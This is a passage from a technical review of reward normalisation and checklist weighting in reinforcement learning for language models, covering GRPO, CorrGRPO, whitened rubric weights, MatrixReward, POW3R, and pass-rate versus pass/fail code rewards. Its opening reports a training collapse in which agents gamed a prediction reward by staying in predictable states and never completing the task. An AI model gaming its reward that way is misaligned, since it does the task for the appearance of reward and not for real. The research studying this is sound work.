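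Runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three, even though the weights differed tenfold. Normalising four values cannot produce advantages that large, but the software normalised all the steps from four attempts together, which made up to 200 values. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, and they used all 50 steps without completing the task. The same collapse occurred with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

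Several changes prevented it in the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward and normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Success only, GRPO | 49.5% |
| With prediction reward, GRPO | 1.0% |
| With prediction reward, no division | 51.6% |
| Success only, no division | 52.6% |
| With prediction reward, all-failure groups left out | 39.6% |
| With prediction reward, each reward normalised separately | 31.2% and 42.2% (two runs) |

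Most of these are single runs, but the gap between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, although the prediction reward then brought no measurable benefit. Normalising the rewards separately also prevented the collapse, but the agents then performed worse than with no prediction reward.

The format reward in the tool-calling runs was small but worth learning, and the model failed to learn it without the division. The prediction reward was dangerous because an agent could keep earning it without getting closer to success.

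### Replacing covariances with correlations

CorrGRPO, published in September 2026, keeps the total reward but replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / √(K + 2 Σ ρ_kl)

Here K is the number of rewards that vary within the group. Hu and colleagues illustrate the change with four answers and three rewards. The first two rewards vary little and have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. The third varies widely and has a correlation of 0.11 with each of the first two. The table shows what each part contributes to the number under the square root.

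| | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Third reward's own term | 14.17 (91%) | 1.00 (19%) |
| First two rewards' own terms | 0.35 (2%) | 2.00 (37%) |
| First reward with second | 0.34 (2%) | 1.95 (36%) |
| Third reward with the others | 0.69 (4%) | 0.44 (8%) |
| Total | 15.55 | 5.39 |

CorrGRPO makes all four advantages in this group 1.7 times as large but keeps their order and ratios, because it only divides the same differences from the group mean by a different number. The method only changes how much one group counts compared with another, so it can't correct an imbalance between rewards within a group. The third reward still accounts for 91% of the variance in the total.

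Hu and colleagues tested it on code, with a chain of four pass/fail rewards. A program must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass all the tests. These rewards were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60. Three other rewards covered the answer's format, similarity to a reference program and speed. They trained on 2,641 programming problems with groups of eight and measured the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

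| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% | 2.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% | 0.8 |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% | 2.3 |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 4.2 |

CorrGRPO's largest gain over GRPO was on the 228 test problems from the training source, where the 7B model solved 55, compared with 36 under GRPO. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on average in tool calling, by 1.8 to 2.7 points.

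The correlations may have little to do with these gains. In a separate run with only two rewards, one for running and one for passing all tests, about 94% of programs ran, while the share passing all tests rose from 36% to 54%. By the formula for nested checks, the correlation between the two rewards rose from about 0.19 to 0.27, which enlarges CorrGRPO's denominator by only 3%.

The cancelled weight is a stronger candidate. The table compares two groups of eight answers. The answers in the first group differ only in that one has the right format, and those in the second only in that one passes the tests. Each entry is the advantage of the better answer. The GDPO entries apply the weights after normalisation and leave out the batch step.

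| | Better format (weight 0.05) | Passes the tests (weight 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| GDPO | 0.13 | 1.59 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.04 | 0.53 |

GRPO treats the two achievements as equal, while the other methods keep the intended ratio of 12 to 1. This should matter most on hard problems, where often no answer passes. One result from Hu and colleagues fits this explanation. With the 7B model, DAPO reached 50.7% when it discarded groups whose answers all passed or all failed the tests, and adding CorrGRPO's denominator raised that by only 0.2 points. But DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways, and CISPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates differently, reached 50.3% without such a filter. The comparison doesn't include a run that changed GRPO only by dropping the division, which would be a better test.

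CorrGRPO can also fail badly when two rewards are perfectly opposed. Suppose that only two rewards vary in a group of four answers, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and that each passes the two answers the other fails. The number under the square root is then zero apart from a safety constant of 0.000001, so the published code divides by 0.001. The resulting advantages are ±250, compared with about ±1 in GRPO. Two unrelated checks that each pass half the time are perfectly opposed in about 5% of groups of four. The problem arises only when the weights are unequal, because equal weights give every answer the same total and therefore an advantage of zero.

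### Removing the correlation between rewards

With both GDPO and CorrGRPO, overlapping rewards still count more than once, so a check that appears three times in a list is added three times. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore "whiten" the normalised rewards, transforming them into uncorrelated rewards of equal variance before adding them. They also use quantile-based normalisation instead of the ordinary kind to limit the effect of outliers. On a small internal model, the combination scored 83.6 on instruction following, compared with 78.6 for GDPO. It scored 21.5 on creative writing, compared with 24.0 for GDPO and 30.1 before training.

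Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, for two rewards with weights a > b > 0, the one with the smaller weight changes sign when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. In the mathematics runs, the model earned the smaller reward only when it put a correct answer in the requested format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Correct answers in the wrong format received the largest advantages. Accuracy kept rising, but the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

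### One mistaken verdict

GDPO's heavier penalty for a lone violation is useful when a program counts tokens, because the count is correct, but less so when a language model judges the checks and may make mistakes. The following example is a calculation, not an experimental result.

Suppose a judge scores eight answers on five equally weighted checks. Answers A to D satisfy all five, and answers E to H fail the first two. Every answer satisfies the fifth check, but the judge mistakenly fails A on it.

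| | A (misjudged) | B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.18 |
| GRPO | 0.13 | 1.21 | −0.94 |
| GDPO on each check, before the batch step | −0.65 | 2.38 | −1.62 |

The mistake removes half of A's lead over the weaker answers with GRPO and three quarters with GDPO. With GDPO, A's advantage also becomes negative, so the update lowers the probability of a fully correct answer. The fifth check has a smaller standard deviation than the first two because only one answer fails it, and dividing by it magnifies the effect of the mistake.

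Such mistakes can be common. If the judge wrongly fails a satisfied check 5% of the time, independently, a check that all eight answers satisfy has exactly one failure in 28% of groups. With three such checks, at least one of them has exactly one failure in 63% of groups. A lone failure also has a larger effect in a larger group, contributing −2.6 to an answer's sum in a group of eight and −7.9 in a group of 64.

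For pass/fail checks in small groups, the distortion is limited because the standard deviations can't differ much, but graded rewards have no such limit. In the runs by Olaleye and colleagues, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and 0.76 among answers that earned it. When all four answers in a group earned it, GDPO scaled these small differences up to unit standard deviation. Bai and colleagues also found that GDPO often concentrated much of a prompt's total advantage on one answer, although they didn't examine whether judge errors were responsible.

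Developers can avoid much of the problem by averaging the checks into a single reward before normalising. A mistaken verdict then lowers an answer's checklist score by only that check's usual share, and normalising the score separately balances it against other rewards. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator this way, using a checklist score for faithfulness to the prompt and a score for human preference. Training on either score alone made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO improved both.

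## How can overlapping checks be found and reweighted?

Developers can compare the wording or verdicts of checks before training and remove those that overlap, or they can keep the overlapping checks and lower their weights. Whitened weights and MatrixReward lower the weights of checks whose verdicts correlate. DIVA and POW3R favour checks on which the model's answers differ, so a duplicated requirement can keep its extra weight. All four methods rely on estimates from a handful of answers, and none can determine from the verdicts alone which requirement matters most.

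Suppose a checklist for a bakery's web page has three checks: the page gives opening hours for all seven days, it lets a visitor tell when the bakery is open on any day, and its tone is friendly. The first two test nearly the same thing and have a correlation of 0.8, while tone is uncorrelated with both. Equal weights give opening hours two thirds of the reward. If the judge's errors have equal variances and the same correlations, the average of the three checks has 51% of the error variance of a single check. Without the second check, it would be 50%, so including that check requires another judge call and slightly increases the noise.

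### Finding the overlap

The easiest way to find overlapping checks is to compare their wording. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* turns each check into a vector that represents its meaning and looks for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. The paper tested this redundancy score on 60 expert-written lists damaged in eight ways, and the score responded only when the damage was added redundant checks.

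Correlated verdicts are a second clue that checks overlap, but they can also reflect a common ability. To separate the two, Yazdani and colleagues used their model of hidden answer quality to measure how much dependence between two checks' verdicts remained after accounting for quality. Quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs. Among the most similarly worded pairs, the share with remaining dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance. Among the least similarly worded pairs, it was within 0.7 points of chance.

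Similar wording is therefore a sign of overlap, but the excess dependence is modest. Deleting every similar pair would probably remove some useful checks. The excess dependence could also come from the judge misreading both checks in a pair the same way.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, look for overlap while they build the list. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), works as follows:

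1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then proposes a list of checks.
2. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a check, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter removes checks that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another removes checks that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

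On one benchmark, the lists grew from an average of 7.4 checks to about 20. The first filter can remove good checks because a weaker model's answer may be better in some respects, such as brevity or caution. Shen, Qiu and colleagues recommend turning off or replacing the filter where this is likely.

### Whitened weights

The remaining checks can still be correlated, so RRD also adjusts their weights. Its derivation concerns a judge that uses the checklist to choose the better of two answers. Let μ be the list of the checks' edges, where a check's edge is the average strength with which its verdict favours the better answer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the checks' errors, which holds their variances and all their pairwise covariances. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of choosing the worse answer is at most exp(−Ξ/2), where

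Ξ = (w'μ)² / (w'Σw)

The numerator is the square of the weighted sum of the edges, and the denominator is the variance of the weighted errors. The ratio is largest when

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

Computing these weights requires μ, and estimating μ requires knowing which answers are better. RRD avoids this by "whitening" the checks, which means transforming them into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance. It then gives the transformed quantities equal weight, which in terms of the original checks means

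w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) 1

where 1 is a list of ones. For the bakery checks, the two opening-hours checks each get a weight of 1/√1.8, or 0.75, for every 1.00 on tone. Opening hours then make up 60% of the reward instead of 67%.

Whitening never brings that share down to half. The share approaches 59% as the correlation approaches 1, because m near-copies of a check together keep √m times the weight of a single check. If all three checks have equal edges, Σ⁻¹μ gives opening hours 53%, which falls to 50% as the correlation approaches 1. Whitened weights would be best only if each opening-hours check had 1.34 times the edge of the tone check. In effect, they treat overlapping checks as individually more informative.

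With equal edges, the best weights raise Ξ by only 8% over equal weights. For such a short list, reweighting mostly changes what the model learns to prioritize and improves the judge's accuracy only slightly.

The experiments separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the method. The first two rows below give the share of answer pairs that GPT-4o, acting as judge, ordered correctly. The other two give scores on BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, after training with Dr. GRPO in groups of eight.

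| | No checklist or training | Equal weights | Weights set by a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| PPE (10,200 pairs) | 67.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.9 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |

Most of the improvement on JudgeBench came from the better list. Whitened weights beat those set by a language model by only about three pairs on JudgeBench, but by more than a hundred on PPE. When the splitting continued until 20 rejections, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. This fits the idea that whitening limits the harm from overlap in long lists. In training, whitened weights scored 1.5 and 2.5 points higher than equal weights. Dr. GRPO doesn't cancel changes in reward scale, so some of that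 gain could come from larger reward differences.

Whitening also has trouble distinguishing overlap between checks from real differences in answer quality. In the derivation, Σ covers only errors, but Shen, Qiu and colleagues estimate it from verdicts on unlabelled answers, and the covariance of those verdicts includes those differences. Two distinct checks that good answers tend to pass together therefore lose weight just as two copies of one check would, although their correlation is useful signal.

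### Weights from spread and overlap

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use a simpler rule. For every check, a judge compares each pair of answers in the group, and an answer's score is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting half. After stretching each check's scores to run from 0 to 1, the method gives check k the weight

d_k = σ_k × (sum of 1 − ρ_kl over the other checks l)

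Here σ_k is the standard deviation of check k's scores, and ρ_kl is its correlation with check l. A check gets a large weight if its scores vary widely across the answers and it ranks them differently from the other checks. A check that gives every answer the same score gets zero weight.

In the bakery example, suppose the three checks have equal standard deviations. Each opening-hours check gets (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0) = 1.2, and tone gets 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing by the total of 4.4 gives each opening-hours check a 27% share and tone 45%. The table compares this method with the others, assuming equal pass rates and edges.

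| Weighting | Share for opening hours, ρ = 0.8 | Share as ρ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 67% | 67% |
| DIVA, or POW3R with one category | 67% | 67% |
| Whitened weights | 60% | 59% |
| *MatrixReward* | 55% | 50% |
| Σ⁻¹μ | 53% | 50% |

The share is exactly half only when there is one other check. With two unrelated checks besides the duplicated pair, the rule gives opening hours 40%, whereas an even split between the three requirements would give 33%. The rule also gives more weight to checks that conflict with others, because a negative correlation makes 1 − ρ greater than 1. A check that good answers tend to fail could therefore get the largest weight.

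*MatrixReward* combines these weights with importance weights set in advance. It then compares each answer's weighted scores with two reference profiles, one containing the group's best score on each check and the other containing the worst. An answer's reward is its distance from the worst profile divided by the sum of its distances from both.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with groups of eight answers and lists of three to five checks. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks when they changed one part of the method.

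| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.0 |
| Weights from principal components | 62.2 |
| Weights from entropy, which ignores correlation | 61.5 |
| Importance weights only | 60.2 |
| Ordinary weighted average in place of distances | 59.8 |
| Separate scores in place of pairwise comparisons | 57.9 |

Adding weights based on spread and overlap raised the score by 2.8 points over importance weights alone. Using entropy weights instead, which ignore correlation, lowered the score by 1.6 points, but entropy also measures spread differently, so not all of the drop is due to overlap. Pairwise comparison made a larger difference of 5.2 points but needs 112 judge calls per group. A version that assesses all the checks in one call per pair needs 28 calls and scored 62.2. The same model judged the answers in training and in the final tests, which may favour methods that fit its preferences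 closely.

Shen, Liu and colleagues also tried a distance that corrects for covariance, as whitening does, and the score fell to 61.1. They observe that whitening gives less weight to the quality that checks share and more to deviations specific to one check.

### Weights from spread alone

*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIVA ("discriminative variance"), which gives more weight to checks whose scores vary more across the candidate answers. In a group of eight, a check that only one answer fails has a variance of 0.109, compared with 0.25 for a check that splits the group evenly. If weights are proportional to variance, the first check gets 44% as much weight as the second. One mistaken verdict therefore does less damage under DIVA than under GDPO, where a lone failure has an outsized effect.

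Cook and colleagues say that weighting checks by their variance keeps redundant constraints from diluting the reward. But two copies of a check have the same variance and get equal weights, so variance is no guide to redundancy. The paper reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, but this result is for the whole method, not the weights alone.

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced POW3R in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*; it is the method that did slightly worse than *RAR²*'s filter in the earlier comparison. They sampled answers to 1,300 prompts and found that about half of the checks gave every answer to a prompt the same verdict. These checks held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories, and the human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with the variance of the verdicts.

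POW3R multiplies each human weight by a factor that moves towards

½ + ½ × (the check's standard deviation / the average in its category)

with limits of 0.67 and 1.5. It then rescales the weights so that each category keeps its share of the reward. Suppose a category has two equally weighted checks, one that half of the answers pass and one that all of them pass. The target factors are 1.48 and 0.67, which would raise the first check's share from 50% to 69%. Each epoch moves the factors only a fifth of the way to their targets, so the share is 54% after the first.

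In a list with one category, taking weight off a check that never varies only enlarges the reward differences produced by the other checks, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that enlargement. Tyagi and colleagues report a 25% to 37% increase in reward spread before normalisation, so this increase is weak evidence of a better training signal. POW3R can still change the advantages by moving weight between checks that vary, or by restoring the influence of a category in which many checks don't vary.

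Giving each category an equal share of the reward can also correct duplication. If both opening-hours checks belong to "completeness" and tone belongs to "style", opening hours and tone each get half of the reward. In six combinations of model and dataset, balancing the categories gained 0.8 to 1.7 points over a plain weighted sum, and POW3R's factors added another 0.8 to 2.2. The paper also reports that POW3R reached a given score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps than the slower of the two alternatives at that score. Compared with the faster one, it needed 2 to 3.5 times fewer. These ratios are approximate because the checkpoints were 83 steps apart.

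The method averaged 53.0 in the *MatrixReward* experiments, below the 54.8 for GRPO with a single overall score. Lists of three to five checks may leave the method little to adjust.

*MatrixReward*, DIVA and POW3R are all vulnerable to noisy judges. A check that the judge passes or fails at random, with equal probability, has the highest possible variance, so it appears to separate answers very well. Repeating the verdicts, as in *RAR²*, would reveal the randomness.

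*Focal Reward* (2026) raises the weight of the checks that answers satisfy least. If no answer passes a check, POW3R lowers that check's weight, while *Focal Reward* raises it. Neither change affects the current group, but with *Focal Reward* the first answer to pass the check gets a larger reward.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with an estimate of each answer's hidden quality. Their model gives check k a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the check separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z passes with probability

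Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the check. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, combined with a prior that favours average quality. Two answers that satisfy the same number of checks can therefore get different rewards.

The model assumes that verdicts are independent at a given quality, and overlapping checks violate this assumption. The model treats the two opening-hours checks as separate evidence, so it overstates the certainty of its estimate of what they measure. Because the two checks agree with each other, the estimated quality can also shift towards measuring opening hours. The leftover redundancy among similarly worded checks shows that the assumption fails mildly in real lists.

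The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with each reward and measured the share of available points it earned, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward | Points earned |
|---|---|
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| Plain weighted average | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Hidden quality | 75.5% |

Each result comes from a single training run. With two other models, the share of checks satisfied under the hidden-quality reward differed from the plain average's by only −0.2 and +0.1 points, so the gain may not generalise. In a separate test with artificial judge errors, the hidden-quality reward stayed closer to the error-free advantages when the errors affected only some of the checks, but the plain average did better when random errors affected all of them.

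The model can also reduce judge calls by selecting the checks expected to be most informative about the current answers. With half of the checks, it scored within 0.1 points of plain averaging with all of them. But the selection also ignores overlap, so after one opening-hours check is judged, it can still rate the other as nearly as informative as before.

### Eight answers are too few for a covariance matrix

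Eight answers judged on 20 checks give only 160 verdicts, fewer than the 190 covariances between pairs of checks. After subtracting each check's mean, the estimated covariance matrix has a rank of at most seven, so it has no inverse and Σ^(−1/2) doesn't exist without some correction. Sixteen answers raise the maximum rank only to 15. This is harder to fix when the checks are written for a single prompt, because answers to other prompts can't be used to estimate their correlations.

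The estimated correlation between any two checks is also unreliable. For two unrelated checks that both vary within a group of G answers, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(G − 1), which is 0.38 with eight answers and 0.26 with sixteen. Many unrelated pairs will therefore look as if they overlap.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues prove that whitened weights are stable if the error in the estimated matrix is at most half of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. For the bakery checks with unit variances, that eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. It falls from 0.2 to 0.05 if the correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.95, so the guarantee requires a more accurate estimate when the checks overlap more.

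Pass rates are easier to estimate, but the estimates are still noisy. Yazdani and colleagues compared separate batches of eight answers to the same prompts. Pass rates in two batches had a correlation of at least 0.94 across all checks, but only about 0.71 among checks with true pass rates between 10% and 90%. In training, predicting the checks' parameters from their text improved results by 1.0 to 1.2 points compared with calculating them from pass rates.

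Another solution is to pool similar checks from different prompts. *MetaRubric* (2026) groups checks by severity and role, and gives each group one shared weight adjustment based on how often the model fails its checks. The adjustments average zero, so they change the relative emphasis without inflating the whole reward. The failure rates come from a separate grading pass, so mistakes in the training verdicts don't feed directly into the weights.

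### Weights that reflect importance

A check whose result never varies may still be the most important one on the list. If every answer to a medical question includes the necessary warning, the warning check has no effect on training at that point. It matters again as soon as one answer omits the warning. *MatrixReward* recalculates its weights for every group, so the check regains weight immediately. POW3R uses factors from earlier epochs, so an omission may at first lower the reward less than it would under the human weights. POW3R limits these factors so that they change the ratio between two weights in a category by at most a factor of 2.2.

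Other methods let the data override human priorities more completely. *Focal Reward* ended up with very similar weights whether it started from equal weights or preset ones. *MatrixReward*'s formula for mixing the two kinds of weight gives the preset weights no influence if they are equal, even if a developer made them equal on purpose.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the importance of checks without looking at any answers. A language model reads the prompt and picks the more important of two checks, seeing each pair in both orders. If it picks the same check both times, that check should get α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number. Otherwise, the two should get equal weights. The method records these ratios in a matrix and takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, which reproduces the ratios exactly if they are all consistent.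 If they are too inconsistent, the model reconsiders its comparisons. On six benchmarks of answer pairs, the resulting weights agreed with the recorded preferences more often than equal or whitened weights did, and they also produced better models in training.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer about longer opening hours explains both the benefits and the drawbacks but loses to a less informative answer whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping checks. Comparing the importance of checks doesn't automatically prevent this. If a model rates all three bakery checks as equally important, every ratio is 1 and opening hours still account for two thirds of the reward. With α = 2, their share would be half only if the model ranked tone above both of the other checks, which would misstate tone's importance. Duplicate checks therefore have to be removed before importance is compared.

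Human weights are also imperfect. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared the weights in 48 expert-written lists with the views of a panel, five expert roles played by a language model, on which checks were essential. In 10 of the lists, the checks judged less essential tended to have larger weights. Some of these disagreements may be the language model's mistakes.

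## Do graded rewards train better models than pass/fail rewards?

Graded rewards do not reliably train better models than pass/fail rewards. In code generation, replacing a pass/fail reward with the share of unit tests passed made models learn faster at first, but their final performance was no better, and they solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Graded rewards did better when researchers chose more carefully what earns credit, although most of those experiments also changed something else. None of the controlled comparisons below reports repeated runs with different random seeds.

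In the IFEval experiment, checklists scored by a language model helped with the smaller judge but not with the larger one. Code allows a cleaner comparison because its checks are unit tests, which almost always return the same result for the same program.

### Unit tests as a checklist

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared strict success, which rewards a program only if it passes every test, with the plain checklist average, which rewards it for the share of tests it passes. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. They kept all other settings the same and did not penalize the models for drifting from their starting versions.

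The table gives results on 403 new problems. A problem counts as solved in 16 attempts if at least one of 16 programs passes every test.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, pass/fail | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, pass/fail | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, leave-one-out | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
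| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one attempt, the pass rate helped in one of four cases, by 0.3 points. With 16 attempts, it did worse in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

A two-point difference on this test is only about eight problems. In the first row's comparison, the model trained on pass/fail solved 15 problems that the model trained on pass rates missed, and missed 8 that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The loss is more convincing because it is similar in size in all four comparisons, though they share the same test problems.

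The first model also learned to solve nearly the same training problems with either reward. Only 97 of the 3,521 problems had different outcomes, split almost evenly, 52 to 45. Partial credit therefore didn't help the model solve a new class of problems.

Using the pass rate as the reward did speed up early learning with GRPO, but much less with the leave-one-out baseline. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while complete solutions are scarce. They also tried using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and pass/fail for the rest. The resulting model scored 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost the same as with pass/fail throughout. Switching therefore avoided the lower 16-attempt score that came from using the pass rate throughout, but the faster start brought no lasting benefit.

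### Why partial passes helped so little

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that tests for the same problem are so strongly correlated that programs pass all of them or none. Among groups whose programs differed in pass rate, 77.5% contained at least three distinct rewards, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups passed some tests but not all.

They then examined the direction of the updates on 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. For each problem, they obtained a correct solution from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, applied one small update based on the pass rates, and measured whether the correct solution became more likely. Its probability hardly changed, but it rose noticeably when they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group of programs used for the update.

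Pass rates can favour programs with worse approaches. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a more useful approach but a logical error scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 classified the failed programs by comparing them with the correct solution. On 318 problems, the failed programs included both near misses and programs with an unsuitable approach. On 116 of these problems, the highest-scoring unsuitable program had a higher pass rate than the highest-scoring near miss.

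In 57% of the 392 groups, the update encouraged at least one unsuitable program and discouraged at least one near miss. With GPT-5.4 as the classifier, this share was 21% to 27%, so the conflict exists, but how often it occurs is uncertain.

The probability test tracks only one correct solution per problem, and an update could have made a different correct solution more likely. The test also can't explain why the pass-rate reward did worse than the pass/fail reward. On these 392 problems, a pass/fail reward would have produced no update, so a weak update is not obviously a disadvantage.

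### Giving rare passes more weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged graded rewards more favourably in *Beyond Binary*, but they used a different graded reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems with an average of 104 tests each. Most tests were easy. On 53% of the problems in the dataset they examined, the untrained model passed more than nine tenths of the tests over 80% of the time.

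Their method, VeRPO, gives a test with pass rate p the weight

e^(−2p) / (number of tests with similar pass rates)

The numerator gives hard tests more weight. The denominator, a smoothed count, prevents a large set of easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones. VeRPO keeps the pass/fail reward by adding a separate advantage for passing the whole test suite.

Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests with a 95% pass rate and 10 hard tests with a 20% pass rate. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

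| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Weighted by difficulty and count | 0.14 | 0.41 |

B scores highest only under the last reward. Whether B is closer to a complete solution depends on the program and can't be determined from the weights.

Easy tests do harm when their results vary together. If all 100 easy tests passed or failed together, their total would have a standard deviation of 22, compared with 4 for the ten hard tests, so the easy tests would account for most of the difference in reward between programs. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to easy tests dominating the group's mean reward, but a test that every program passes raises that mean without affecting the advantages.

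In the main experiments, the model could revise a program after seeing the test results, with up to four attempts in total. The table gives the success rate on Codeforces (a set of competition problems) and the average over five coding benchmarks.

| Training reward | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, GRPO | 31.6% | 51.5% |
| Pass/fail, with a discount for extra attempts | 34.7% | 52.5% |
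| Plain pass rate | 29.4% | 50.7% |
| Plain pass rate plus discounted pass/fail | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| VeRPO weights alone | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| VeRPO weights plus discounted pass/fail | 40.4% | 55.0% |

A plain pass-rate reward did slightly worse than a pass/fail reward, as Li and colleagues found. The full method beat GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but about three of those points remain without partial credit. The fairer comparison is with the discounted pass/fail reward, which the full method beat by 5.8 points on Codeforces and 2.4 on average.

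VeRPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 points when the model had only one attempt in both training and testing. Partial credit may be more useful when the model can revise its work, since it can repair a program that passes some tests. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO beat GRPO by 3.5 points on average.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, but their model solved 40.4% of problems with one attempt and 55.3% with 16, no better than when the reward was the plain pass rate. Their weights didn't correct for the number of easy tests. When Wang and colleagues removed both that correction and the pass/fail term from VeRPO, its average fell to 51.7%, about the same as GRPO's, so these two features are the most likely reasons for VeRPO's better results.

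Wang and colleagues measured only the average success rate of individual solutions. They didn't measure how often at least one of several independent solutions succeeds, and that is the measure on which Li and colleagues found the consistent loss.

### The loss at many attempts

A model can become more accurate on the first attempt while producing less varied answers, which makes further attempts less useful. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why a pass/fail objective doesn't prevent this. Every passing answer earns 1, so a model that always writes the same correct program has the same expected reward as one that writes a hundred different correct programs.

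Indifference alone doesn't make a model less varied, but the updates can. Suppose a simple model has one parameter for each possible program and writes two correct programs, one 20% of the time and the other 10%. The exact gradient for each parameter is

π(y) × (R(y) − mean reward)

The more common program therefore gets twice the push of the other. The imbalance grows, and the objective contains nothing to reverse it.

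A penalty for drifting from the starting model can protect variety. If a(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is proportional to

a(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

The probabilities of all passing answers are multiplied by the same factor, so they keep their original proportions. But a real model may be unable to represent this distribution. Dymetman gives an example with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. After training with β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on one of those nine.

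This could explain why training on pass/fail rewards reduces variety, particularly in the experiments by Li and colleagues, which had no drift penalty. It doesn't explain why training on pass rates did worse. A program that passes every test earns 1 under either reward, so neither reward favors one complete solution over another. Dymetman points out in Remark 2.2 that any reward with several best answers has this problem.

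It is also unclear whether lost variety caused the lower scores. Li and colleagues don't report how many problems the untrained models solved in 16 attempts. The models trained on pass rates may instead have learned fewer of the rare solutions to hard problems.

For example, suppose one of 16 programs passes every test, seven pass 90% of the tests, and eight pass 20%.

| GRPO advantage | Pass/fail reward | Pass rate |
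|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | 3.87 | 1.24 |
| Passes 90% of tests | −0.26 | 0.96 |
| Passes 20% of tests | −0.26 | −1.00 |

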